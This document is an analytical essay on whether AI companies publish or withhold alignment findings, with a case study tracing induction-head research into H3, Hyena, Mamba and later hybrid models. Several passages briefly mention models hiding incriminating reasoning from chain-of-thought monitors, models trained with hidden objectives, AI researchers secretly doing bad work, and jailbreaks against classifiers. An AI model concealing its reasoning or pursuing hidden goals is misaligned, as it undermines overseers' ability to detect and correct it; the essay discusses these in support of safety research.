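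AI companies share some findings with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all its members in March 2025, to exchange information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with other leading AI companies next.

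Sharing findings with this group makes sense for preventing misuse, because these companies can fix the weaknesses they hear about. But the group is a poor fit for Soares's purpose, because its members are among the companies most able to use an alignment finding to build a more capable model, and the agreement has no provision against advancing capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests comes closer to addressing the problem of capability side effects. It sorts information into three tiers, for the public, for trusted networks and for the few parties who need it to reduce a risk, and recommends wider release only when there is high confidence that the release will do no harm. Methods for drawing more capability out of a model, such as fine-tuning, go in the middle tier, so they may be shared with trusted networks, which include other AI developers.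 Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish these methods, but the group could not reach enough agreement.

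## What AI companies say about the findings they do not publish

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some safety findings with each other, but each company decides what to publish. Anthropic explained its approach in *Core views on AI safety*, which it released in March 2023 and still had on its website in summer 2026.

### Anthropic's three categories

Anthropic sorts research into three categories. Alignment capabilities covers training methods such as RLHF, and alignment science checks whether those methods work. The third category, capabilities research, includes making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

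Anthropic has a publication rule only for capabilities research. It generally doesn't publish this work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic sells models, so it plainly has a commercial reason as well, but it doesn't mention one.

Anthropic is also cautious about demonstrating what its models can do, even when it doesn't publish how they work. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

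Anthropic gives no publication rule for the two kinds of alignment research, but its strategy would make little sense if it kept them private. It plans for several scenarios, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is possible but takes a lot of work, Anthropic wants to find safe ways of training powerful systems and "propagate" them, so other developers would have to learn the methods. If alignment is practically impossible, Anthropic wants to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, but governments would be unlikely to halt AI development because of evidence they hadn't seen. Secrecy would do little damage only if alignment is easy, and Anthropic thinks its own choices matter much less in that case.

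### Methods that belong in two categories

Alignment capabilities are the difficult category, because a method that aligns a model often makes it more valuable too. Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the model's values come from a written constitution rather than indirectly from large amounts of human feedback. An AI gives much of the feedback instead.

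Constitutional AI makes the model's intended values easier to inspect and spares the company a lot of human labour. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic warns that AI could speed up AI research and so make progress especially fast. It thinks this has already begun, and cites Constitutional AI and models that write code as examples. So Anthropic had published a method that, by its own account, was part of the speed-up it worried about.

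The categories describe the researcher's goal, which may have little to do with how a reader uses the result. Suppose someone at Anthropic found a way to do RLHF with half as many human judgments. The method would improve a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the company would generally keep it private. It would also make an honest and harmless model cheaper to train, which is the purpose of alignment capabilities. Anthropic's statement gives no rule for choosing between the two categories.

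A reader of the statement noted that Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid speeding up AI, yet much of Claude's usefulness presumably came from RLHF and similar training, which Anthropic counts as safety research. The reader suggested that the company also be slower to publish some of its alignment methods and some of its interpretability research.

### Review case by case

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company doesn't consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It judges each release separately, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI. For difficult cases it has a formal review procedure for information hazards. He declined to describe in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish because he thought doing so would be irresponsible.

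This is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does when the answer is unclear. MIRI could have described its private-by-default policy in nearly the same words, and so could a group that publishes everything unless somebody objects. The two policies differ in whether someone has to justify publishing a finding or withholding it, and Olah doesn't say which Anthropic requires.

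A reply on the LessWrong page *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* points out that Anthropic's procedure is much less public than Conjecture's. Olah's reason for silence applies to the review criteria, since a list of topics Anthropic considers dangerous would show competitors where to look. It doesn't explain why the company couldn't reveal who reviews a paper, how long reviews usually take, or how often reviewers decide against publication. Conjecture named its coordinator and published its voting rules without revealing any research.

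The vagueness led to a dispute in 2024. A critic observed that Anthropic had a large safety team but had published only about five safety papers that year. The critic added that the company had never formally committed to publishing its safety research, although several of its leaders had said in interviews that it published this research. The critic suspected that Anthropic was withholding methods for supervising models and protecting them against misuse, perhaps to keep a lead over its rivals.

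Other people offered more innocent explanations. One was that publishing research on how attackers get past a model's safeguards can help attackers. One person had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to check papers that were probably fine. If so, some findings stayed private because nobody had time to clear them, rather than for safety or profit.

Anthropic has published far more since then. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists 11 items for 2024, 37 for 2025 and 19 for the first seven months of 2026, including a few announcements. Part of the increase comes from the blog's format, which allows short notes and early findings that wouldn't make a full paper. Still, the list suggests that Anthropic doesn't keep its safety work private as a rule. But a count of published work doesn't show how much is unpublished, and the unpublished work could include the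 most useful results.

### OpenAI's charter and its later principles

OpenAI published most of its research in 2018, but predicted in its charter that year that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter commits OpenAI to getting other developers to adopt the research that makes AGI safe.

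OpenAI's reasons for publishing less all concerned safety, as Anthropic's did five years later. The two companies also left open what to do with research relevant to both safety and capabilities. InstructGPT was an example of such research, and OpenAI published the method while selling access to the model.

The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could then hardly justify keeping a finding secret for commercial reasons. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the other project qualified, and it left the details to later agreements.

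In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published *Our principles*, which lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He promises to continue technical work on alignment but doesn't mention publishing research. Euronews (2026) treated the document as a new version of OpenAI's charter. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it isn't clear whether its commitment to share safety research still holds. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and a short explanation of whether this commitment still holds would have helped keep that promise.

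Altman does explain one change of mind. OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers needed to run the model, and he now calls that worry misplaced. He credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new level of capability so that society can get used to it. A company with this view has less reason to regret a publication that brings the next level sooner. But OpenAI didn't know beforehand that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless, so waiting may still have been reasonable.

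### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI was more open about mixed motives when it released o1 in September 2024. This model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see only a model-written summary of that reasoning. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning.

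The safety argument is that developers may one day be able to catch a model manipulating a user by reading its reasoning. This works only if the reasoning shows how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because the model might then learn to leave out the incriminating parts. As a result, the raw text may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want its customers to read.

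A critic objected that this doesn't follow, because OpenAI could show the reasoning and still not train on it. One possible answer is that customers who saw offensive reasoning would complain, which would tempt the company to train it away. OpenAI didn't make this argument in its announcement.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision to hide that reasoning. He is probably right about the motive, since a large collection of worked solutions is valuable training material.

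Each of the three reasons would justify a different restriction. If OpenAI only wanted to avoid confusing ordinary users, it could hide the reasoning unless someone asked for it. To protect monitoring, it could refuse to train on the reasoning and show the raw text to safety researchers who agreed to keep it confidential. Hiding the raw text from every customer makes most sense if the company is worried about copying, although embarrassment would also explain it.

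The same announcement shows why safety and capabilities can be so hard to separate. OpenAI gave scores for o1-preview, an early version of the model, and for its older GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in a difficult mathematics contest for schools | 9% | 45% |
| Safe answers to difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks | 71% | 93% |

OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and found evidence that better reasoning directly made the model harder to misuse. To get the same improvement, a rival's safety team would need a model that reasons about as well as o1. OpenAI would have had to share the training method that made o1 worth buying to help that team fully. The announcement reports o1's scores but doesn't include that method.

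### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of publishing, had tightened its rules for releasing research. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (Investing.com, 2025), certain papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. Former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini model look weak beside OpenAI's GPT-4.

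The reasons in this account are commercial. DeepMind defended the delays by saying it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It did not claim that the delays made anyone safer, so it at least did not mislead anyone about the motive.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is harder to explain, because a company normally has little commercial reason to hide a rival's flaws. DeepMind may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix them, which would be a safety reason, or feared that OpenAI would respond with a paper on Gemini, which would be a commercial one.

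The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. She worried that research would slow down, which is the effect that people who withhold alignment findings hope to have on AI capabilities. But all three accounts rest on the same newspaper report, and none of them identifies alignment papers as a target of the embargo.

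Safe Superintelligence has said less than any of these companies. Ilya Sutskever started it after leaving OpenAI, which he co-founded and where he was chief scientist until 2024. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, and little else was known about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). That month he gave a rare interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who lists alignment among its topics. Sutskever said current methods lacked something important that his company was working on, but he couldn't disclose the details.

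The company's name suggests a safety reason for this silence. An obvious commercial reason is that an unpublished idea may be the most valuable thing a young AI company owns. One observer suspected that the company had no important ideas its competitors lacked, and that secrecy conveniently hid this. Outsiders cannot tell which of these three explanations is correct.

### How to tell a safety reason from a commercial one

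Outsiders can't observe a company's motives for withholding a finding, but they can often see what it does with the finding. They can ask whether the company shares it with safety teams at rival companies, whether it ever lifts the secrecy, and whether it uses the finding in its own products. The answer to the last question shows whether the company accepts the restraint it imposes on everyone else.

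If a company shares an unpublished finding with a rival, that is good evidence that it did not keep the finding from the public mainly for commercial reasons. A refusal to share is much weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because a company that sincerely fears faster AI development also has good reason not to tell another AI company. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that companies with a safety reason share such findings with a rival's safety team 40% of the time, and companies with a commercial reason do so 5% of the time. Sharing would then favour the safety explanation by eight to one, while refusing would favour the commercial explanation by only about 1.6 to one (95% against 60%).

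Companies do cooperate in testing. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models at the same time in 2025, and Anthropic published its findings in August. Each company let a competitor look for embarrassing behaviour, but a company can take part in such an exercise without explaining how it trains its models.

When a company ends its secrecy can also indicate why it withheld a finding. A company that fears faster AI development should be willing to publish once the danger has passed, for example because other groups have found the same thing. A fixed delay, like the six months reported at DeepMind, fits a commercial motive better, since it gives the company a head start regardless of the risk. It can also fit a safety motive if someone needs a known amount of time to repair a flaw. Publication after a competitor rediscovers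 the finding doesn't help distinguish the motives, because rediscovery removes both reasons for secrecy.

Use in the company's own products is the hardest of the three to interpret. If a company says that a training method is too dangerous to publish and then sells a model trained with it, it slows its competitors down but not itself. A company protecting a commercial secret would do the same. But the company may also believe that it will handle the method more carefully than others would, and that it has to keep up with them to do useful safety research. Anthropic believes something like this, and it uses its unpublished capabilities research to build the models it studies.

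| What the company withheld | Shared with rivals' safety teams? | When does the secrecy end? | Used in the company's own products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities research | No known arrangement | No stated condition | Yes |
| Anthropic's first Claude, from spring 2022 | No known arrangement | When public models had nearly caught up | No, until Anthropic released it |
| OpenAI's raw reasoning text from o1 | No known arrangement | No stated condition | Yes |
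| Papers under DeepMind's embargo | Not reported | After six months, for certain papers | Not reported |
| Safe Superintelligence's research | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Of the cases in the table, Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the best evidence of a safety motive, because it probably hurt the company commercially. Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and might have gained many customers and investors. By contrast, a company that keeps a training method secret usually benefits from it. The company may have a good safety reason, but outsiders learn little from hearing it, because the company would have kept the method secret for commercial reasons anyway.

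### What the companies released in 2025 and 2026

The companies share tests most freely. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models, and it added 70 scenarios in January 2026. In December 2025 it released Bloom, which automatically builds tests for a chosen trait. AuditBench followed in March 2026, with 56 language models that have hidden behaviours built into them so that researchers can check whether their methods find them.

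Other companies can run all of these tests without learning how to train a better model. Publishing them also helps Anthropic's business, because a company gains influence when its competitors adopt its tests. A company can therefore have commercial reasons for openness too, especially about alignment science.

Anthropic also publishes work on training methods. In May 2026 it described how to teach a model the content of the document that sets out its intended behaviour, so that later alignment training carries over better to new situations. Another Anthropic paper, from June 2025, introduced an algorithm for drawing out a language model's skills without human supervision. The algorithm could help a safety team when people can no longer judge a model's answers, but it could also help a company improve a product. Anthropic published it, so the company does not withhold every alignment method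 that might improve capabilities.

A paper on a method still contains much less than the full recipe for a commercial model, which includes the training data and the order and amount of each kind of training. Outsiders sometimes also have to wait for a model they can experiment on. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model with a hidden objective and used it to practise detecting such objectives. Until Anthropic released an open-source replication in December, other researchers could read about the exercise but would have had to build a similar model themselves to repeat it.

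Companies may have a good reason to describe more of their protective systems than they release. In February 2025 Anthropic reported on Constitutional Classifiers, which filter out attempts to misuse a model. Experts attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic's summary gives this result but does not announce a release of the classifiers. An attacker with a private copy could test tricks on it until one worked. A copy would also save a competitor some money, so not releasing the classifiers benefits Anthropic whether or not security is the reason.

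OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a description of its safety practices. It says it publishes fundamental research on making models resistant to attacks such as jailbreaks. The same passage partly credits practical work on alignment and on the quality of its human-written training data for making its models safer, but does not say that OpenAI publishes that work. Other developers would probably find the practical details at least as useful as the fundamental research, but so would their product teams.

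### When AI agents do the research

Anthropic has published results on the AI agents it now uses for some of its alignment research. In March 2026 it presented A3, an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with very little human help. In April it reported on agents that worked on an open alignment problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. They did better than human researchers, and Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

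Anthropic's three categories don't fit such a system well. An agent that can improve a model's behaviour by running experiments could probably also look for cheaper ways to train it, if someone gave it that problem. The finding that agents can outperform people at improving a model's behaviour is a good example of Bostrom's idea hazard, since it might encourage a competitor to automate its own research. Anthropic may have thought its competitors were already doing so. It may also have wanted other alignment researchers to have the same help.

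None of the companies discussed here appears to have announced a new publication policy in response to AI doing more of its research. Anthropic has left its 2023 statement in place. Altman writes that AI's behaviour will become harder to predict as the technology advances, and that OpenAI is prepared to revise its positions, but he doesn't apply this to publishing.

Automation could change a policy's effect even if its wording stays the same. Olah described a procedure in which Anthropic weighs each release separately. If the company was already short of people who could do this in 2024, agents that produce findings much faster would make the backlog worse. If reviewers can clear five findings a week and the agents produce 50, for example, nine out of ten will stay private, however harmless they are, and the policy will in effect keep findings private by default. Anthropic could let AI systems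 do some of the reviewing, but it would then rely on their judgment of which findings are dangerous while it is still studying whether AI systems that do research might secretly do bad work.

### A promise from a company at the frontier

Some critics think Anthropic's promise not to speed up AI progress means little, because the company builds some of the most capable models in the world. Even without a paper, a new model can speed up the field by showing competitors what is possible, attracting investment and pressing other companies to release their own models sooner. One reader of the 2023 statement ranked the options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating one in public, and releasing one to customers, which a company can do without revealing any of its training methods.

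This criticism has become stronger since Anthropic held back the first Claude. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier. Critics report that some early supporters thought Anthropic had promised not to do this. Anthropic employees have replied that avoiding this was a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. The written statement supports the employees, since Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities.

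Anthropic argues in its defence that safety research needs the most capable models. It expects some of the worst problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, work only on large models. If the most cautious researchers stayed far behind the frontier, they would study the wrong systems. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research must not end up speeding the release of dangerous technology, and calls the decision a balancing act.

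That is a reason to build such models, and perhaps to sell them to pay for the research, but it doesn't answer the complaint that doing so speeds up AI. A better reply is that the promise is narrower than the critics assume. Customers can see what Claude does, but they can't work out from its answers how Anthropic made its training more efficient. If a competitor would need a year to discover that method but a week to learn it from a paper, Anthropic delays the competitor by nearly a year by keeping it private, whatever else it sells.

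Anthropic's rule on publishing reduces how much it speeds up AI, by an amount nobody outside the company can estimate. Critics can accept this and still be right that Anthropic speeds up AI overall. To show that it is willing to slow itself down, Anthropic would have to hold back something it could sell, as it did in 2022.

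## Whether withholding a finding slows AI capabilities

Withholding a finding slows AI capabilities only if someone would have used it to build more capable systems and would not soon have found it anyway. Researchers can't test this directly, because they can't observe what would have happened if they had made the other choice. But they can trace how a few published safety results were used in later papers and products, and they can use the general pace of progress to estimate roughly how much withholding a finding slows capabilities while it stays secret.

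### Induction heads

The best-documented case is Anthropic's work on induction heads, which Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned only briefly when they proposed selective release. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published it in March 2022 as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They wanted to work out what happens inside language models so that people could fix the models' safety problems and anticipate new ones.

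A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head attends to the token marked as following "cat", which is "sat", and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

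Olsson and colleagues suspected that heads like these produce most "in-context learning", a model's ability to predict text better when it has more preceding text to use. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved in models with more than one layer. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary.

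A later experiment supports them, at least for fairly small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off all the induction heads during an artificial prediction task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. One with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, and switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

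### What H3 took from them

None of this was meant to make AI more efficient. Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In 2022 they worked well on audio but poorly on language, and it wasn't clear whether they lacked something essential or had received less engineering effort.

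Nine months after Anthropic's paper, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two miniature languages to find out. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". They cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly:

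| Task | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | Attention | H3, the new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86% | 78% | 100% | 99.8% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. They built a layer, H3, that could do both:

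output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the two SSMs are state space models with different memories. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later "a" again. The shift memory holds the last few tokens, so it still has a trace of "a" when the model reads "3". The first multiplication uses that trace to pass "3" to the diagonal memory, which keeps it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication passes the stored "3" to the output. This is rather like an induction head, which also begins by recording what came before each token.

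H3 also drew on other work, though. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less compute, and they credited associative recall to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks. They mostly got a diagnosis from Anthropic, along with a reason to expect that results on such tiny tasks would carry over to real language.

The results carried over to ordinary web text, where H3 nearly matched a transformer of the same size, about 125 million parameters. The transformer had a perplexity of 20.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

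| Design | On its own | With two ordinary attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 beats the older design by 3 points. When both models have two attention layers (right-hand column), its lead shrinks to 0.2, presumably because attention can do the recall that the older design couldn't. So a hybrid could beat the transformer in this test even without the layer that the induction head task had inspired.

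### Hyena and the cheap test

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and removed attention. They were more explicit about drawing on interpretability research, describing their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They also made the tasks harder. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

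In language modelling, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer while using, by the paper's count, about 20% less training computation. A smaller Hyena model saved almost no computation. Hyena overtook the fastest attention software at input lengths somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens it was 100 times faster.

The designs also ranked in the same order on the miniature tasks as on a large collection of real text. This may be the more important side effect, because an engineer with a new idea for a layer can test it in a two-layer model on a miniature task and drop it if it fails, before paying to train a real language model.

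It's hard to see how Anthropic could have prevented this by leaving something out of its paper, which contained no recipe for a better model. The useful part was the finding itself, that this kind of recall matters a great deal in language models, and alignment researchers wanted to know that too.

### Did any of it reach the leading models?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, presents the H3 and Hyena designs as a real example of a worry about publishing interpretability research that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought the designs were unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the danger more seriously because of them.

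Lawrence Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with capability gains before, but that as far as he knew, none of those gains had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. He didn't conclude that publishing everything is safe, because so few advances last that one learns little from each case, and a single success could have a very large effect.

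This family of designs has lasted better than the post predicted. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) introduced a state space model that selects what to remember and what to forget based on each token. They wrote that they built on intuition from tasks including induction heads, and they based Mamba's architecture partly on that of H3, which Dao had also worked on. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

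Companies then started mixing such layers with ordinary attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token, plus a few attention layers. During generation, an attention layer uses more memory with each token, while a Mamba-2 layer uses a fixed amount. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had extended the design to 550 billion parameters by June 2026.

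Another branch includes Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors presented in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba-2. According to *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), one of the Qwen3.5 models uses it. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended it into Kimi Delta Attention. Their hybrid model outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. It also needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and generated text up to six times as fast with a million-token context.

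In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses this design. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69. Kimi (2026) conceded at the launch that K3 trailed the best proprietary models. The developers of those models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the models use a similar design.

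So Chan's statement needs amending, because some of the strongest open models in the world can now be linked to a safety paper through a series of citations and borrowed designs.

### How much credit the safety paper deserves

Withholding Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads would probably not have slowed AI capabilities much. The "delta rule" in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which corrects an old memory instead of just adding to it, had been brought to linear attention by researchers in 2021. Networks that learn what to forget are decades old. H3's influence also came partly from its fast software, which had nothing to do with induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, calls that software a direct ancestor of later code.

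The hybrids also leave much of the recall to ordinary attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers help determine what to look for and the attention layers look it up. This is consistent with the small 0.2-point lead in H3's own results. Fu and colleagues drew on Anthropic's work to teach the linear layers to recall, which matters less in a model that keeps some attention layers for that job.

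If Anthropic had kept induction heads secret, Fu and colleagues would still have had linear attention and associative recall, but they might have taken longer to see what the older designs were missing. Those designs scored 86% and 78% on associative recall, which looks like a modest weakness. Their scores of 36% and 7% on the induction head task are much harder to ignore. A delay of some months seems plausible, though this is a guess.

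One reply to the case study argued that another approach may not help at all when there are already several easy ways to do something, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem can help enormously. It was responding to the claim that interpretability will mostly help capabilities because capabilities are easier to advance. In 2022, there were already several possible ways to make long-text models cheaper. On this view, withholding a finding slows capabilities most when the finding is the only known way to make progress on a problem.

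### RLHF

Companies certainly used RLHF, but people disagree about whether they would have made the same progress without the alignment researchers who developed it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, gave his answer in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

He argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. It would become more important later, but by then it would be more certain that somebody else would have developed it. More generally, he expected accidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, for much the same reason Ryan gave in his reply to Leake. He also thought holding RLHF back would have made people underestimate what their models could do, so progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt.

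Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the first of these claims baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

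InstructGPT's training began with imitation too, so Christiano's alternative was available. People had also been training machines on human feedback for years before 2017. If the 2017 paper had not been published, some company would very likely still have tried human feedback on language models by 2022.

But even a small delay to ChatGPT might have mattered, because its release increased the money and attention going into AI. If RLHF brought that release forward by a few months, the investment probably sped up capabilities more than the method itself did. RLHF also gave companies practice in using reinforcement learning on language models, which they later used to train reasoning models such as o1. Christiano's estimate is harder to defend if it has to include that effect too, though it's a stretch to blame a paper about Atari games and simulated robots for everything that followed.

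Like Anthropic, Christiano also thought that later alignment work depended on RLHF, so withholding it would have had a price.

### Interpretability in training

A more direct side effect would be for developers to use interpretability while they train a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They then pushed the model towards a bad trait during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait from the data. When they stopped pushing after training, the model behaved better than it would have otherwise, with little loss on a test of general knowledge.

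This improves safety and has so far added hardly any general ability. It would also make a product better, since customers don't like invented facts. A commenter on the case study thought researchers could get more results like this by studying models' values instead of trying to understand networks in general. Another doubted it, because a broad study is more likely to turn up problems that nobody knew to look for.

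### What a short lead is worth

Most findings advance capabilities much less than RLHF did. Suppose an alignment team discovers a way to train the same model with 5% less computation, and other groups would find it within a year. How far behind would those groups be if the team kept it secret?

That depends on how fast everyone's methods are improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared models across many tests and got higher estimates. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a saving of *s* is worth

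t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g

years of ordinary progress. With s = 0.05 and g = 3, that comes to 0.047 years, or 17 days. At sixfold a year it is about 10 days.

| Training computation saved | Progress it is worth at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 days | 10 days |
| 20% | 74 days | 45 days |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 15 months |

So secrecy keeps the rivals about 17 days behind for a year, until they find the method themselves and catch up. If someone builds AGI during that year, it might come 17 days later. If AGI is more than a year away, the delay is close to zero, apart from any delay caused by rivals not being able to build on the finding in the meantime.

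The same reasoning limits how much delay withholding a large finding can cause. A method that saves 90% of compute is equivalent to about two years of progress, but if others discover it after one year, withholding it can delay any milestone by at most a year.

Rivals can also buy more hardware. If the computation they use grows fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient, withholding a 5% saving delays them by only about a week. But an organisation that found and withheld ten separate improvements of this size could delay its rivals by nearly six months if their hardware did not grow, although an alignment group that productive would be unusual.

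### Rare insights

The same formula can quantify Hobbhahn and Chan's expectation that a few findings will have most of the impact. In a hypothetical set of 100 alignment findings, 99 would each save 0.1% of training computation and one would save 90%. At a threefold improvement a year, publishing all 99 small findings would advance capabilities by about a month, and publishing the large one would advance them by about two years (if nobody else would have found it by then).

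Past progress seems to have been lopsided in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of computation, so anyone who tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

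This is the main reason to worry about Chan's "single success". No alignment result so far appears to have mattered as much as the transformer, but a theory that explained why networks learn what they learn might, particularly if Lucius is right that alignment and capabilities require the same understanding. Others might also take much longer to find such a theory than a 5% improvement that dozens of engineers are already close to. Withholding is therefore most likely to slow capabilities when the finding is a big, strange idea, and it does very little for the ordinary results that cautious researchers mostly worry about.

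### When AI systems do the searching

A withheld finding may already take less than a year to rediscover. Kimi reports that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up its low-level code. K3 also reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, work that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The company presumably picked favorable examples. Still, a system could find something like a 5% saving in training computation by trying thousands of variations and scoring each one.

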